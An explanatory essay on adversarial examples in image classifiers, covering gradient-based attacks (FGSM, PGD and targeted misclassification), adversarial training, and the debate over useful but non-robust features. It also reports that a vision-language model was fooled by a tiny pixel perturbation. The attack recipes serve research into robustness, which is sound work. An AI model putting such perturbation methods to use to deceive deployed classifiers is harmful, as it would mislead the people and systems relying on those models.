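# Non-robust predictive features and what they show about an image classifier's target

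## What are adversarial examples, and what question do they raise about a classifier's target?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For example, an image classifier that correctly labels a photo of a dog can report a cat with near-total confidence after the colours of the pixels are shifted by a percent or so in a carefully computed pattern, though a person still sees the same dog. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and made one from every image they tried. Current systems still make this kind of error. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) got Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, to report a cat in a photo of a dog by changing each pixel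 by at most 1.6% of the intensity range.

Adversarial examples are a security problem wherever someone has a motive to fool a model. They also raise the question of what a classifier has learned to do. A program that names dogs correctly in ordinary photos may have learned to recognise dogs, or it may have learned something else that gives the same answers on such photos.

### Training a classifier

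To a computer, a photo is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 of them. A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "dog", "cat" or "frog". Modern image classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. They output a probability for each label, and the most probable label is the answer.

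People create the training examples by collecting photos and labeling each one with the name of what it shows. These pairs of photos and labels come from the training distribution, which describes which photos turn up, how often, and with which labels. A training set is a finite sample from it. The loss measures how bad the network's output is on one pair, and is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. For a dog photo, this loss is 0.01 if the network gives "dog" a probability of 99%, and 4.6 if it gives 1%.

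Standard training lowers the average loss over the training set. An algorithm repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which is the direction that raises the loss fastest, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Engineers then measure accuracy on a test set of pairs drawn from the same distribution but not used in training. A high test score is therefore evidence of accuracy on ordinary photos. A dog photo with a carefully computed pattern of tiny colour shifts will practically never appear in the test set by chance.

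### Finding the perturbation

One can also hold the parameters fixed and take the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gradient shows which parts of a photo to lighten or darken slightly to increase the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) turned this into a one-step attack that moves every colour value by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. With ε at 0.1, a network misclassified 87% of the altered photos from CIFAR-10 and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97%. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes that include dogs and cats.

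Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation of why such small changes have such a large effect, using a model that multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size *m* and every input value changes by ε in the direction that increases the total, the total rises by ε*mn*. With ε and *m* fixed, this rise grows with the number of values, so it is 49 times larger for the 224-by-224 photo than for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values. Random noise doesn't have this effect because its effects on the total mostly cancel. Szegedy and colleagues found such a difference on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A network still classified about half the digits correctly under noise strong enough to make them hardly readable, but it classified none correctly under computed perturbations about one-sixteenth that size.

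Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the many-step version and the usual attack in this field. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it roughly as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where $x^t$ is the picture after *t* steps, *y* the correct label, θ the fixed parameters, *L* the loss and α the step size. The symbol Π stands for the projection: after each step, the algorithm pulls any change that has grown too large back to the edge of what the rules allow. To turn the dog into a cat specifically, an attacker puts "cat" in the place of *y* and steps downhill, so that the loss for the answer "cat" shrinks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered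 tightly, without outliers. That is decent evidence that PGD gets close to the worst that any gradient-following attack could find, though it cannot exclude a rare, much worse point.

The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much an attacker may change an image, and its meaning depends on how the change is measured. Under the L-infinity norm, the budget caps the change to any single colour value. With values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 3% of the range. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker may concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) allowed an L2 change of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, which is a little over 2/255 per value if spread evenly. They allowed 3 on a reduced version of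 ImageNet, a large photo collection, with nine broad classes. For comparison, the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* puts the typical L2 distance between two ImageNet pictures at about 130.

A budget roughly approximates the judgement "this looks the same to a person", which no simple formula captures. For example, shifting the dog photo sideways by one pixel makes no difference to a viewer but can exceed the budget by a wide margin.

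### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to train on the attacks. Standard training minimises the average loss on unmodified examples; adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst allowed version of each example:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack, which PGD runs again for each batch of pictures during training. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters so that the classifier gives the attacked pictures their original labels. Keeping *y* fixed as δ changes builds in the assumption that every picture within the budget still shows what the original showed. That assumption is information about human perception that standard training does not include.

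Adversarial training partly works. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network reached 95.2% accuracy on ordinary photos after standard training. After adversarial training at 8/255, it scored 87.3% on ordinary photos and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack of the same size. Network size also mattered. When the researchers trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although standard training could make them accurate.

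Robust models, meaning those produced by adversarial training, have improved a good deal since, but attacks still fool them and they are still less accurate on ordinary photos than standard models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with standard ones. The most robust model for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 classifies 93.6% of ordinary photos and 75.28% of attacked ones correctly, while the best standard model classifies 99.5% of ordinary photos correctly. Robust models' accuracy on ordinary photos was on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower than that of standard networks of the same or a similar design, depending on the dataset and budget.

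### Explanations before 2019

One early suspected cause was overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training sample along with the real regularities. A network with many parameters can classify every training photo correctly and still behave arbitrarily on inputs between them. Szegedy and colleagues similarly suggested that adversarial examples might lie in "pockets" so rare that a test set almost never hits one, but so dense that there is one near virtually every photo, much as there is a rational number near every real number.

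Adversarial examples transfer, meaning that one made for a given model often fools another, separately trained model. Accidental pockets alone would not explain this, because each network should have different ones, and a perturbation made for one network should then act on another like random noise. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer when they split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained a network on each, and made adversarial examples for one of the two. At the smallest size that always fooled the first network, the perturbations gave the second an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar strength. When they enlarged the perturbations by more than half, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of the new size.

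Goodfellow and colleagues added two results that are hard to explain if adversarial examples exploit quirks of individual networks. They trained twelve networks from different random starting points and had them classify jointly, which should average out such quirks. Examples aimed at only one of the twelve still fooled the group 87.9% of the time. In another test, when a deep network and a much simpler classifier both misread an altered digit, they chose the same one of the nine possible wrong digits 84.6% of the time. One would not expect the wrong answers to match so often if each model's errors came from its own quirks.

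Overfitting may still contribute. In the split-MNIST experiment, most of the damage from the smallest perturbations was limited to the network they were made for. But because some adversarial examples transfer between models, flaws peculiar to each model cannot be the whole explanation.

In another family of explanations, adversarial examples result from high-dimensional geometry. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a fully specified toy problem. The task is to say which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point lies on. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors when tested on 20 million more. They then used PGD to search for errors, moving each point only along its own sphere so that the correct answer could not change. On the inner sphere, the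 errors this search found were on average 0.18 away from the random starting points. By comparison, the nearest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

A simpler network showed how a classifier can be this accurate and still make such errors. Its boundary between the two classes is always an ellipsoid, described by 500 numbers, one per axis, and it classifies every point correctly only if each number is between about 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it too made no errors on 20 million test points, yet well over half of its numbers were outside that range (Gilmer and colleagues give 325 in their text and 394 in a figure caption). For a typical point, the effects of the faulty axes cancel when the network adds them up, but an attacker can cause an error by moving the point along one of those axes. When the researchers started this network from a perfect solution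 and trained it further, the average loss kept falling, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. With 50 million training points, however, the same network got all 500 numbers within the correct range.

They also proved a bound that holds for any classifier on this problem. If a classifier gets a fraction *p* of the inner sphere right in *n* dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

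$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions this gives about 0.10. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever way one draws the equator. Even if a classifier's errors all huddle around one pole, a cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, and so almost to everybody.

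It is doubtful how much of this carries over to photos, as Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged. For MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had its nearest errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so geometry alone does not force errors to be that close. Even for the spheres, *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives an argument that a different method, which uses distances between data points, can avoid almost all natural and adversarial errors with a modest amount of data. Ilyas and colleagues also object that people do train reasonably robust classifiers on standard image datasets, which would be impossible if geometry imposed an absolute barrier.

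Transfer is hard to explain here as well, because the bound limits how far away the errors are but doesn't specify their location. Two classifiers could have their errors at opposite poles, so that a step that fools one would lead away from the other's errors.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave a better, though partial, answer. They proposed that models trained on the same task learn similar things from the data and so end up with similar weights, which is why the same small changes to an image fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues claimed in 2019 that the similar things these models learn include patterns that do predict the label on ordinary photos but that a tiny change to the image can flip.

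### The question about the target

Well before that claim, Goodfellow and colleagues had concluded from adversarial examples that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the worry that we may think we have trained a machine to recognise birds when it has learned some "squiggly alien set" of images that leaves out obvious birds and includes obvious non-birds.

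Research on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, distinguishes two kinds of failure in unfamiliar situations. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a learned system stays competent but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training, and capability misgeneralization occurs when it stops being competent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a goal as a task that the system's behaviour can be interpreted as solving, so the term doesn't imply desires and can apply to a classifier. However, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) notes that the two failures are difficult to tell apart in systems trained on labelled examples, and gives adversarial examples as a case.

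The classifier confidently labels the altered dog photo "cat", and other networks often agree, yet it still labels unaltered dogs "dog", so the error doesn't look like plain incompetence. At least three readings fit these facts. On the wrong-goal reading, training gave the classifier a target other than naming the animal, and the altered photo is a case where the two targets lead to different answers. On the label-prediction reading, the classifier is doing exactly what it was trained to do, predicting labels from whatever predicts them, and the alteration has added real evidence for the label "cat". On the concept-mismatch reading, the classifier's target is naming the animal, as intended, but its concepts of "dog" and "cat" differ from ours.

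## What makes a feature predictive but non-robust?

The label-prediction reading relies on the predictive but easily flipped patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. Part of the later dispute is about which patterns their formal definition includes. They state the definition for two classes, with the label *y* equal to +1 for, say, cats and −1 for dogs, but it extends easily to more.

### The definitions

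"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function *f* that takes an image and returns a number. It could measure how furry the pictured object is, or be a weighted sum of all the pixels that means nothing to a person. The paper shifts and rescales each feature so that its average over the training distribution D is zero and its average square is one. Otherwise, multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as informative.

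A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

The product *y·f(x)* is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign and negative when their signs differ. The largest ρ that satisfies the inequality is the feature's usefulness. It cannot exceed 1, and if the two classes are equally common, it is the correlation between feature and label. Reversing the sign of a negatively correlated feature makes it useful.

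A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of changes to the image *x* that the perturbation budget allows, and "inf" is the lowest value an attacker can give the product using those changes. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) calls the left-hand side the feature's robust usefulness.

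A useful, non-robust feature has a usefulness clearly above zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0, so its robust usefulness is negative. This condition is fairly demanding because the attack has to reverse the feature's correlation with the label on average. A feature still counts as robust if an attack only weakens that correlation.

### Why the standard loss makes no distinction

In this framework a classifier multiplies each of its features by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and answers according to the sign of the total. A neural network fits the description if one takes as features the numbers in its penultimate layer, from which the last layer computes the answer. Ilyas and colleagues use the simplest loss that rewards agreement with the label:

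$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[y\left(b+\sum_{f} w_f f(x)\right)\right] = -\,b\,\mathbb{E}[y]-\sum_f w_f\,\mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right]$$

The right-hand side contains each feature's weight multiplied by its usefulness, and no other property of the feature. Raising a weight by one unit lowers the loss by the feature's usefulness, so two equally useful features lower it equally, even if only one is robust. The commonly used logarithmic loss is more complicated, but it too depends only on the features' values on unmodified images, not on how those values change when the images are slightly altered.

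Adversarial training changes this because it evaluates the loss at the perturbed input *x* + δ. For a classifier with a single feature and a positive weight, the adversarial loss is the negative of the weight times the feature's robust usefulness. If that usefulness is negative, a larger weight raises the loss, so training reduces the weight.

The argument concerns the loss, and the training procedure may still favour some features over others. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, studied an idealised network that is infinitely wide and learns in very small steps. Such a network's prediction can be split into a sum of separate functions, which they tested one by one on CIFAR-10 photos of cars and planes. The functions the network learns earliest tended to be robust. Many others were useful but non-robust, and looked random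 to people.

### Ten thousand weak pixels

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, devised an example simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose an image has a label *y* of +1 or −1 and 10,000 pixels, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.03*y* and variance 1. A single pixel's sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all the pixels also has mean 0.03*y*, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01, because independent noise mostly cancels. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

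If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.06 against the label, the average has mean −0.03*y*, and its sign is wrong about 99.9% of the time. Each shift is small compared with the pixel's random variation, which has a standard deviation of 1, but the shifts are all in the same direction, so averaging does not cancel them.

To apply the definitions, we first scale the average. Its average square is 0.03² + 0.01² = 0.001, so we divide by √0.001, or about 0.0316. The usefulness is 0.03/0.0316, or about 0.95, and the robust usefulness is (0.03 − 0.06)/0.0316, or about −0.95. With a budget of 0.01 instead of 0.06, the robust usefulness would be about 0.63 and the same feature would count as robust. Whether a feature is robust depends on the budget, which people choose. This is partly why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon.

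Tsipras and colleagues' images also have one strong pixel, which equals *y* in 95% of images and −*y* in the rest. Its usefulness is 0.90, and the attack lowers it only to 0.84. But the fragile average is slightly more useful than the strong pixel, so putting weight on the average reduces the simple loss more. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier misclassifies a fraction δ of ordinary images of this kind, its accuracy under the attack is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary images therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack, however much training data it had.

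Non-robust features can exist without such a strict conflict between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust boundary exists, but standard training finds a fragile one because the fragile feature also helps lower the loss.

Adversarial examples also transfer in Tsipras and colleagues' setting, because any two classifiers trained in the standard way on such images will rely on the same weak pixels.

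### A formula for linear features

Goh worked out robust usefulness for every linear feature, meaning every weighted sum of the pixels. If *a* is the list of weights and the pixels have mean zero, the scaled feature is

$$f(x)=\frac{a^{T}x}{\|a\|_{\Sigma}}, \qquad \|a\|_{\Sigma}=\sqrt{a^{T}\Sigma a}, \qquad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[xx^{T}]$$

The denominator is the typical size of the weighted sum over the distribution. Because the feature is linear, *f(x + δ)* = *f(x)* + *f(δ)*, so the attack adds a term that does not depend on the image:

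$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right]=\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]+\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\frac{y\,a^{T}\delta}{\|a\|_{\Sigma}}\right]$$

The sign of *y* makes no difference to the last term, since an attacker who may add δ may also subtract it. The lowest value that *a*ᵀδ can reach within the budget is −ε‖*a*‖\*, where ‖*a*‖\* is the so-called dual norm, defined as the largest value of *a*ᵀδ for a perturbation of size 1. This gives

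$$\text{robust usefulness}=\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]-\epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_{*}}{\|a\|_{\Sigma}}$$

The ratio compares how far an attacker can move the feature with how much it varies without an attack. Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker moves every pixel by the full ε, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. For the average of the 10,000 pixels, each weight is 1/10,000, so they sum to 1. Dividing by 0.0316 gives a ratio of about 31.6, and multiplying by 0.06 gives 1.90. The robust usefulness is 0.95 − 1.90 = −0.95, as before.

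Goh then looked for such features in the CIFAR-10 photos of trucks and frogs. His candidates were the data's singular vectors, uncorrelated patterns that together make up all the variation between the photos. The less the photos vary along a pattern, the more fragile it is against an L2 attacker. The fine-grained patterns were fragile but less useful, and no single pattern stood out as both useful and non-robust. But when Goh added up all the patterns below a certain robustness, giving each the sign that agreed with the label, the sum was both. This sum works like the average of the weak pixels, but in real photos.

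### Two measures of distance

Pooling many weak signals is one source of fragility. Ilyas and colleagues analysed another, which arises when the data vary much more in some directions than in others. In their model, images of the two classes come from normal distributions with opposite centres, *μ* and −*μ*, and the same covariance matrix Σ\*, which describes how widely each class scatters in each direction. (Goh's Σ also includes the difference between the classes.) Standard training here means choosing the centre and covariance that make the data most probable, and the resulting classifier labels an image *x* by the sign of *x*ᵀΣ\*⁻¹*μ*.

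In an example with two measurements, the first has mean 2*y* and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 0.2*y* and standard deviation 0.05. The classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 2 for the first and 80 for the second. The second should get the larger weight because its mean is four standard deviations from zero, compared with two for the first. But an attacker who starts at the centre of a class has to move the first measurement by 10 to change the classifier's answer, and the second by only 0.25.

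The natural measure for such data is the Mahalanobis distance, which is how many standard deviations apart two points are. A step of 0.25 is a quarter of a standard deviation along the first measurement and five standard deviations along the second, but both steps use the same amount of the attacker's L2 budget. Ilyas and colleagues attribute vulnerability in this model to the mismatch between the Mahalanobis and L2 distances.

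Their first theorem replaces the hard budget with a price *C* on the squared size of a perturbation. (The printed statement has the unsquared size, but the proof needs the square.) If the variances in the *d* directions are σ₁ to σ_d, the attack raises the loss by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(1+\frac{1}{C\sigma_i-1}\right)^{2}-d$$

For a given total variance, this is smallest when all the variances are equal, and then the two measures agree up to scale. With *C* at 500, the two measurements above give an increase of about 24. Splitting the same total variance evenly between them would give an increase of about 0.016.

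The theorem is of limited use for explaining non-robust features because *μ* does not appear in its formula. The loss in this model measures how improbable a point is for its own class, and the attacker raises it by pushing points away from their class centre, whether or not the direction of the push separates the classes. A narrow direction with no information about the label therefore adds as much to the loss as an equally narrow informative one. The theorem also doesn't explain the 10,000-pixel example, where all the weak pixels have the same variance. There the attacker benefits from the L-infinity budget, under which 10,000 shifts of 0.06 add up to an L2 distance of 6, exactly the distance between the two class centres.

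The second theorem describes adversarial training in a slightly relaxed version of the problem, where the budget limits the average squared size of the perturbations. For small enough budgets, training still finds the true centre, but instead of the true covariance it learns

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_*+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}I+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_*+\tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^{2}}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, which represents equal variance in every direction, and λ falls as the budget grows. The learned measure of distance is thus a blend of the data's and the attacker's. In the two-measurement case, a budget of about 0.05 doubles the standard deviation that the classifier assumes for the second measurement, and its weight falls from 80 to 20. At a budget of about 0.31, the formula gives both measurements a weight of about 1.7. The nearest point of the boundary is then 1.5 from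 the class centre instead of 0.25, and accuracy on unmodified data has dropped from practically 100% to 98.6%. Ilyas and colleagues accordingly describe adversarial training as imposing a prior, a preference about which features to use that does not come from the data.

A third theorem shows that adversarial training reduces the largest possible angle between the line joining the two class centres and the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the image. In the two-measurement case, this angle falls from 83 degrees to 40 at the larger budget. This may help explain the observation by Tsipras and colleagues that the gradients of robust models look more meaningful to people.

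### Features that satisfy the definition for the wrong reason

Goh also found a flaw in the definition. A robust, useful feature mixed with a fragile one that carries no information about the label can meet the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. For example, suppose Tsipras and colleagues' images had an extra noise pixel with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, whatever the label. A perturbation within the budget of 0.06 can move this pixel by three standard deviations. If we scale the pixel to unit variance, add it to the strong pixel and rescale the sum, Goh's formula gives the last row of this table.

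| Feature | Usefulness | Robust usefulness at a budget of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| One weak pixel | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of 10,000 weak pixels | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| Strong pixel | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Strong pixel mixed with noise pixel | 0.64 | −1.53 |

The average and the mixture both count as useful and non-robust, but they have different implications for the classifier's target. An attack on the average changes the pattern that predicts the label, so the altered image contains what would ordinarily be good evidence for the wrong class. An attack on the mixture works mainly through the noise pixel, which is not evidence for any class, and the strong pixel still indicates the correct one, so a classifier that relied on the mixture would simply have a defect.

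Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows a feature to mix a robust, useful part with a non-robust, useless one, but answer that their experiments rule this out. In one experiment, they perturbed every training picture slightly towards the next class on the list, gave it that class's label, and trained a new classifier on the result. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discussion and Author Responses* that if the original network had relied on such mixtures, the perturbations would have flipped only the useless part. The robust part would still have indicated the original class, so the new classifier would have learned to connect it with the wrong label and failed on ordinary photos. Instead, it did far better than chance on them.

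This answer shows that some of what the perturbations change is predictive in its own right, but a network could rely on mixtures as well. It also leaves the definition unchanged. Goh agrees that the experiment distinguishes the two cases, but calls finding a succinct definition that does so an open problem. Engstrom and colleagues leave a more precise framework to future research.

Nakkiran (2019) makes a broader objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calling the definition "vacuous". He argues that it gives every distribution non-robust features, and gives every robust feature a non-robust twin that agrees with it on all the data. Such a twin is easy to construct because any function counts as a feature. Digital photos usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so a picture with a value between two levels never occurs. The twin can equal the robust feature on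 every possible photo and take the opposite of the nearest photo's value everywhere in between. It then predicts labels exactly as well as the original, but an attacker can reverse it by changing one colour value by less than a level.

No one would expect a network to learn that function, so the objection does little to weaken claims about the features that trained networks use. It is a more serious problem for the claim that non-robust features are a property of the data. If every dataset contains them, they cannot explain why one dataset produces fragile classifiers and another doesn't. Nakkiran concludes that the definition depends strongly on the family of classifiers considered. Engstrom and colleagues do not address the objection that the definition is vacuous, but elsewhere in their reply they concede that not every model will necessarily learn the useful, non-robust features in its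 data, and that perhaps only certain network designs can.

Later researchers have mostly dealt with the problem by narrowing what counts as a feature. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) defines a feature as a single unit in a network's penultimate layer. Tsilivis and Kempe define features as the functions that make up their idealised network's prediction, and measure usefulness by accuracy instead of correlation. They say that only Goh had explicitly exhibited useful, non-robust features before, and only for linear models. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues count a feature as truly useful only if it helps under several different training methods.

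Robustness has no settled meaning either. Ilyas and colleagues test each feature against the perturbation that is worst for that feature, whereas Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, use the one that is worst for the whole model. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) calls a feature non-robust if an attack changes its value a lot, even if it doesn't predict a class label, so the useless noise pixel would count. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) compares two more definitions. By the first, a feature is robust if an attacker cannot close the gap between its average values in the two classes. By the second, it is robust if an attacker cannot make its distribution in one class resemble that in the other. If the averages are 2.1ε apart and the attacker shifts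 each class by ε towards the other, a gap of 0.1ε remains, so the feature is robust by the first definition. But the two distributions may now be almost identical, which makes it non-robust by the second.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, keep the original formulas but use a practical test to decide whether an adversarial example exploits a feature of the data. They train four more copies of the network from different random starting points and check how much the perturbation changes the copies' joint output. A large change indicates a pattern that all the networks learned from the data, while little or no change indicates a quirk of the network under attack. The test assumes that separately trained copies learn much the same features, which they expect to be false for some network designs and datasets. They also think the two kinds of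 adversarial example probably lie on a spectrum, in which case no definition would separate them cleanly.

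## How was it shown that classifiers rely on such features?

Ilyas and colleagues studied indirectly whether trained networks use useful, non-robust features, because nobody can list the features in a photo collection and delete the non-robust ones by hand. They altered the training pictures, trained new classifiers on them in the standard way, and tested these classifiers on ordinary photos from the original test set. If a new classifier does well on those photos, what it learned from the altered pictures must also predict labels on ordinary ones.

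### Rebuilding pictures to match a robust model

In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from a dataset. They started with a robust model, a ResNet-50 (a common 50-layer network) trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, and treated the values in its penultimate layer as its features. They wanted a training set in which these features predict the label as well as before and no other features predict it.

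To rebuild a frog photo, the researchers record the robust model's penultimate-layer numbers for it. They then take another training picture at random, perhaps a truck, and adjust its pixels in 1,000 steps of gradient descent so that the model's numbers for it come close to those for the frog:

$$\min_{x_r}\;\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

Here *x* is the frog photo, $x_r$ is the picture being adjusted, and *g* is the function that turns a picture into the penultimate-layer numbers. No perturbation budget limits how much the truck picture can change. The researchers label the finished picture "frog". They repeat the process for every training photo and call the result the robustified dataset.

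The random starting picture matters because any feature that the descent does not change comes from the truck. The truck was chosen without regard to the label "frog", so such features are useless for predicting that label. This assumes that the descent leaves the other features unchanged, which Ilyas and colleagues could not guarantee.

As a control, they built a second dataset the same way but took the numbers from a standard model. The pictures in this "non-robust dataset" mostly still look like their starting pictures, so a person would see a truck labelled "frog". The table gives the accuracy of the resulting classifiers on the original CIFAR-10 test set.

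| Training | Ordinary photos | Attacked, L2 budget 0.25 | Attacked, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on original photos | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original photos | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, on the robustified dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, on the non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robustified pictures produced a classifier that withstood about half of the weaker attacks. Training on the control pictures produced almost no robustness, so the rebuilding procedure alone does not explain the gain. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new classifier had a different architecture from the original model, which suggests that the pictures don't simply encode the original model's parameters.

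The new classifier was still far less robust than the model that supplied the features. When the experiment started from random noise instead of photos, the classifier correctly labeled 77.33% of its own training pictures under the weaker attack, 62.49% of rebuilt test pictures, and 48.27% of ordinary test photos. So some of the robustness does not carry over to new pictures of the same kind, and more is lost because rebuilt pictures differ from real ones.

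These robustness figures are reliable only if the attack is strong enough. Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps and also tried a different loss function, and accuracy levelled off at 48.27% both times. But Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, trained four smaller networks on the published robustified dataset and tested them with a second attack, AutoAttack. At an L2 budget of about 0.5, the networks classified between 27% and 64% of photos correctly under PGD, but only between 0.2% and 7% under AutoAttack.

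AutoAttack is a set of four attacks, some of which use no gradients. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) used it to test 49 models and found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, but the difference exceeded 30 percentage points for only eight. The drop that Tsilivis and colleagues found is therefore unusually large for some of their networks. They attribute it to overconfidence. Their networks assigned such high probabilities to the correct classes that the gradient of the loss almost vanished around those photos, so PGD could not use it to work out how to change them.

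It is unclear how far this applies to the original ResNet-50. Tsilivis and colleagues chose each network's learning rate by its accuracy under attacks such as PGD, which may have favoured networks whose weaknesses PGD misses. The alternative loss that Ilyas and colleagues tried also compares the network's raw scores directly, so overconfidence should affect it less. However, *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* (2022) reports that another ResNet-50 was trained on a dataset rebuilt from a robust model with a budget of 1.0. It had some robustness to small perturbations, but at the full budget it classified 1.1% of photos correctly, compared with 48.5% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

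I would use the robustified dataset to support only the modest claim that changing just the training pictures can make a classifier somewhat harder to fool with small perturbations. The result for the non-robust dataset is more reliable because the 87.68% is accuracy on ordinary photos, which does not depend on the choice of attack.

### Relabelling adversarial examples

Pictures in the non-robust dataset can be changed greatly, so we cannot tell exactly what the new classifier learned from. Ilyas and colleagues' other construction is more tightly controlled, because each picture differs from an ordinary photo only by a small perturbation.

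The experiment starts with a standard ResNet-50 and its training photos. For each photo, the researchers choose a target class and run 100 steps of PGD to make the ResNet-50 classify the photo as that class. They limit the change to each photo to an L2 norm of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class version of ImageNet. They then replace the photo's label with the target class, so a photo that still looks like a dog to a person might be labeled "cat". They train a new classifier from scratch on these pictures, using standard training, and test it on unmodified photos with their correct labels.

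The dataset has two versions. In D_rand, the target class is random. In D_det, it is always the next class on the list. "Cat" comes after "dog" on the Restricted ImageNet list, so all dogs there get the label "cat", and all cats get the label "frog".

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test photos | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet test photos |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
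| D_rand | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| D_det | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. In Restricted ImageNet, 118 of the 203 original ImageNet categories are dog breeds, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58% if each category supplies equally many test photos. Training on D_det would not lead a classifier to do this, because the most common label in D_det is "cat", which is correct for only about 2.5% of the test photos.

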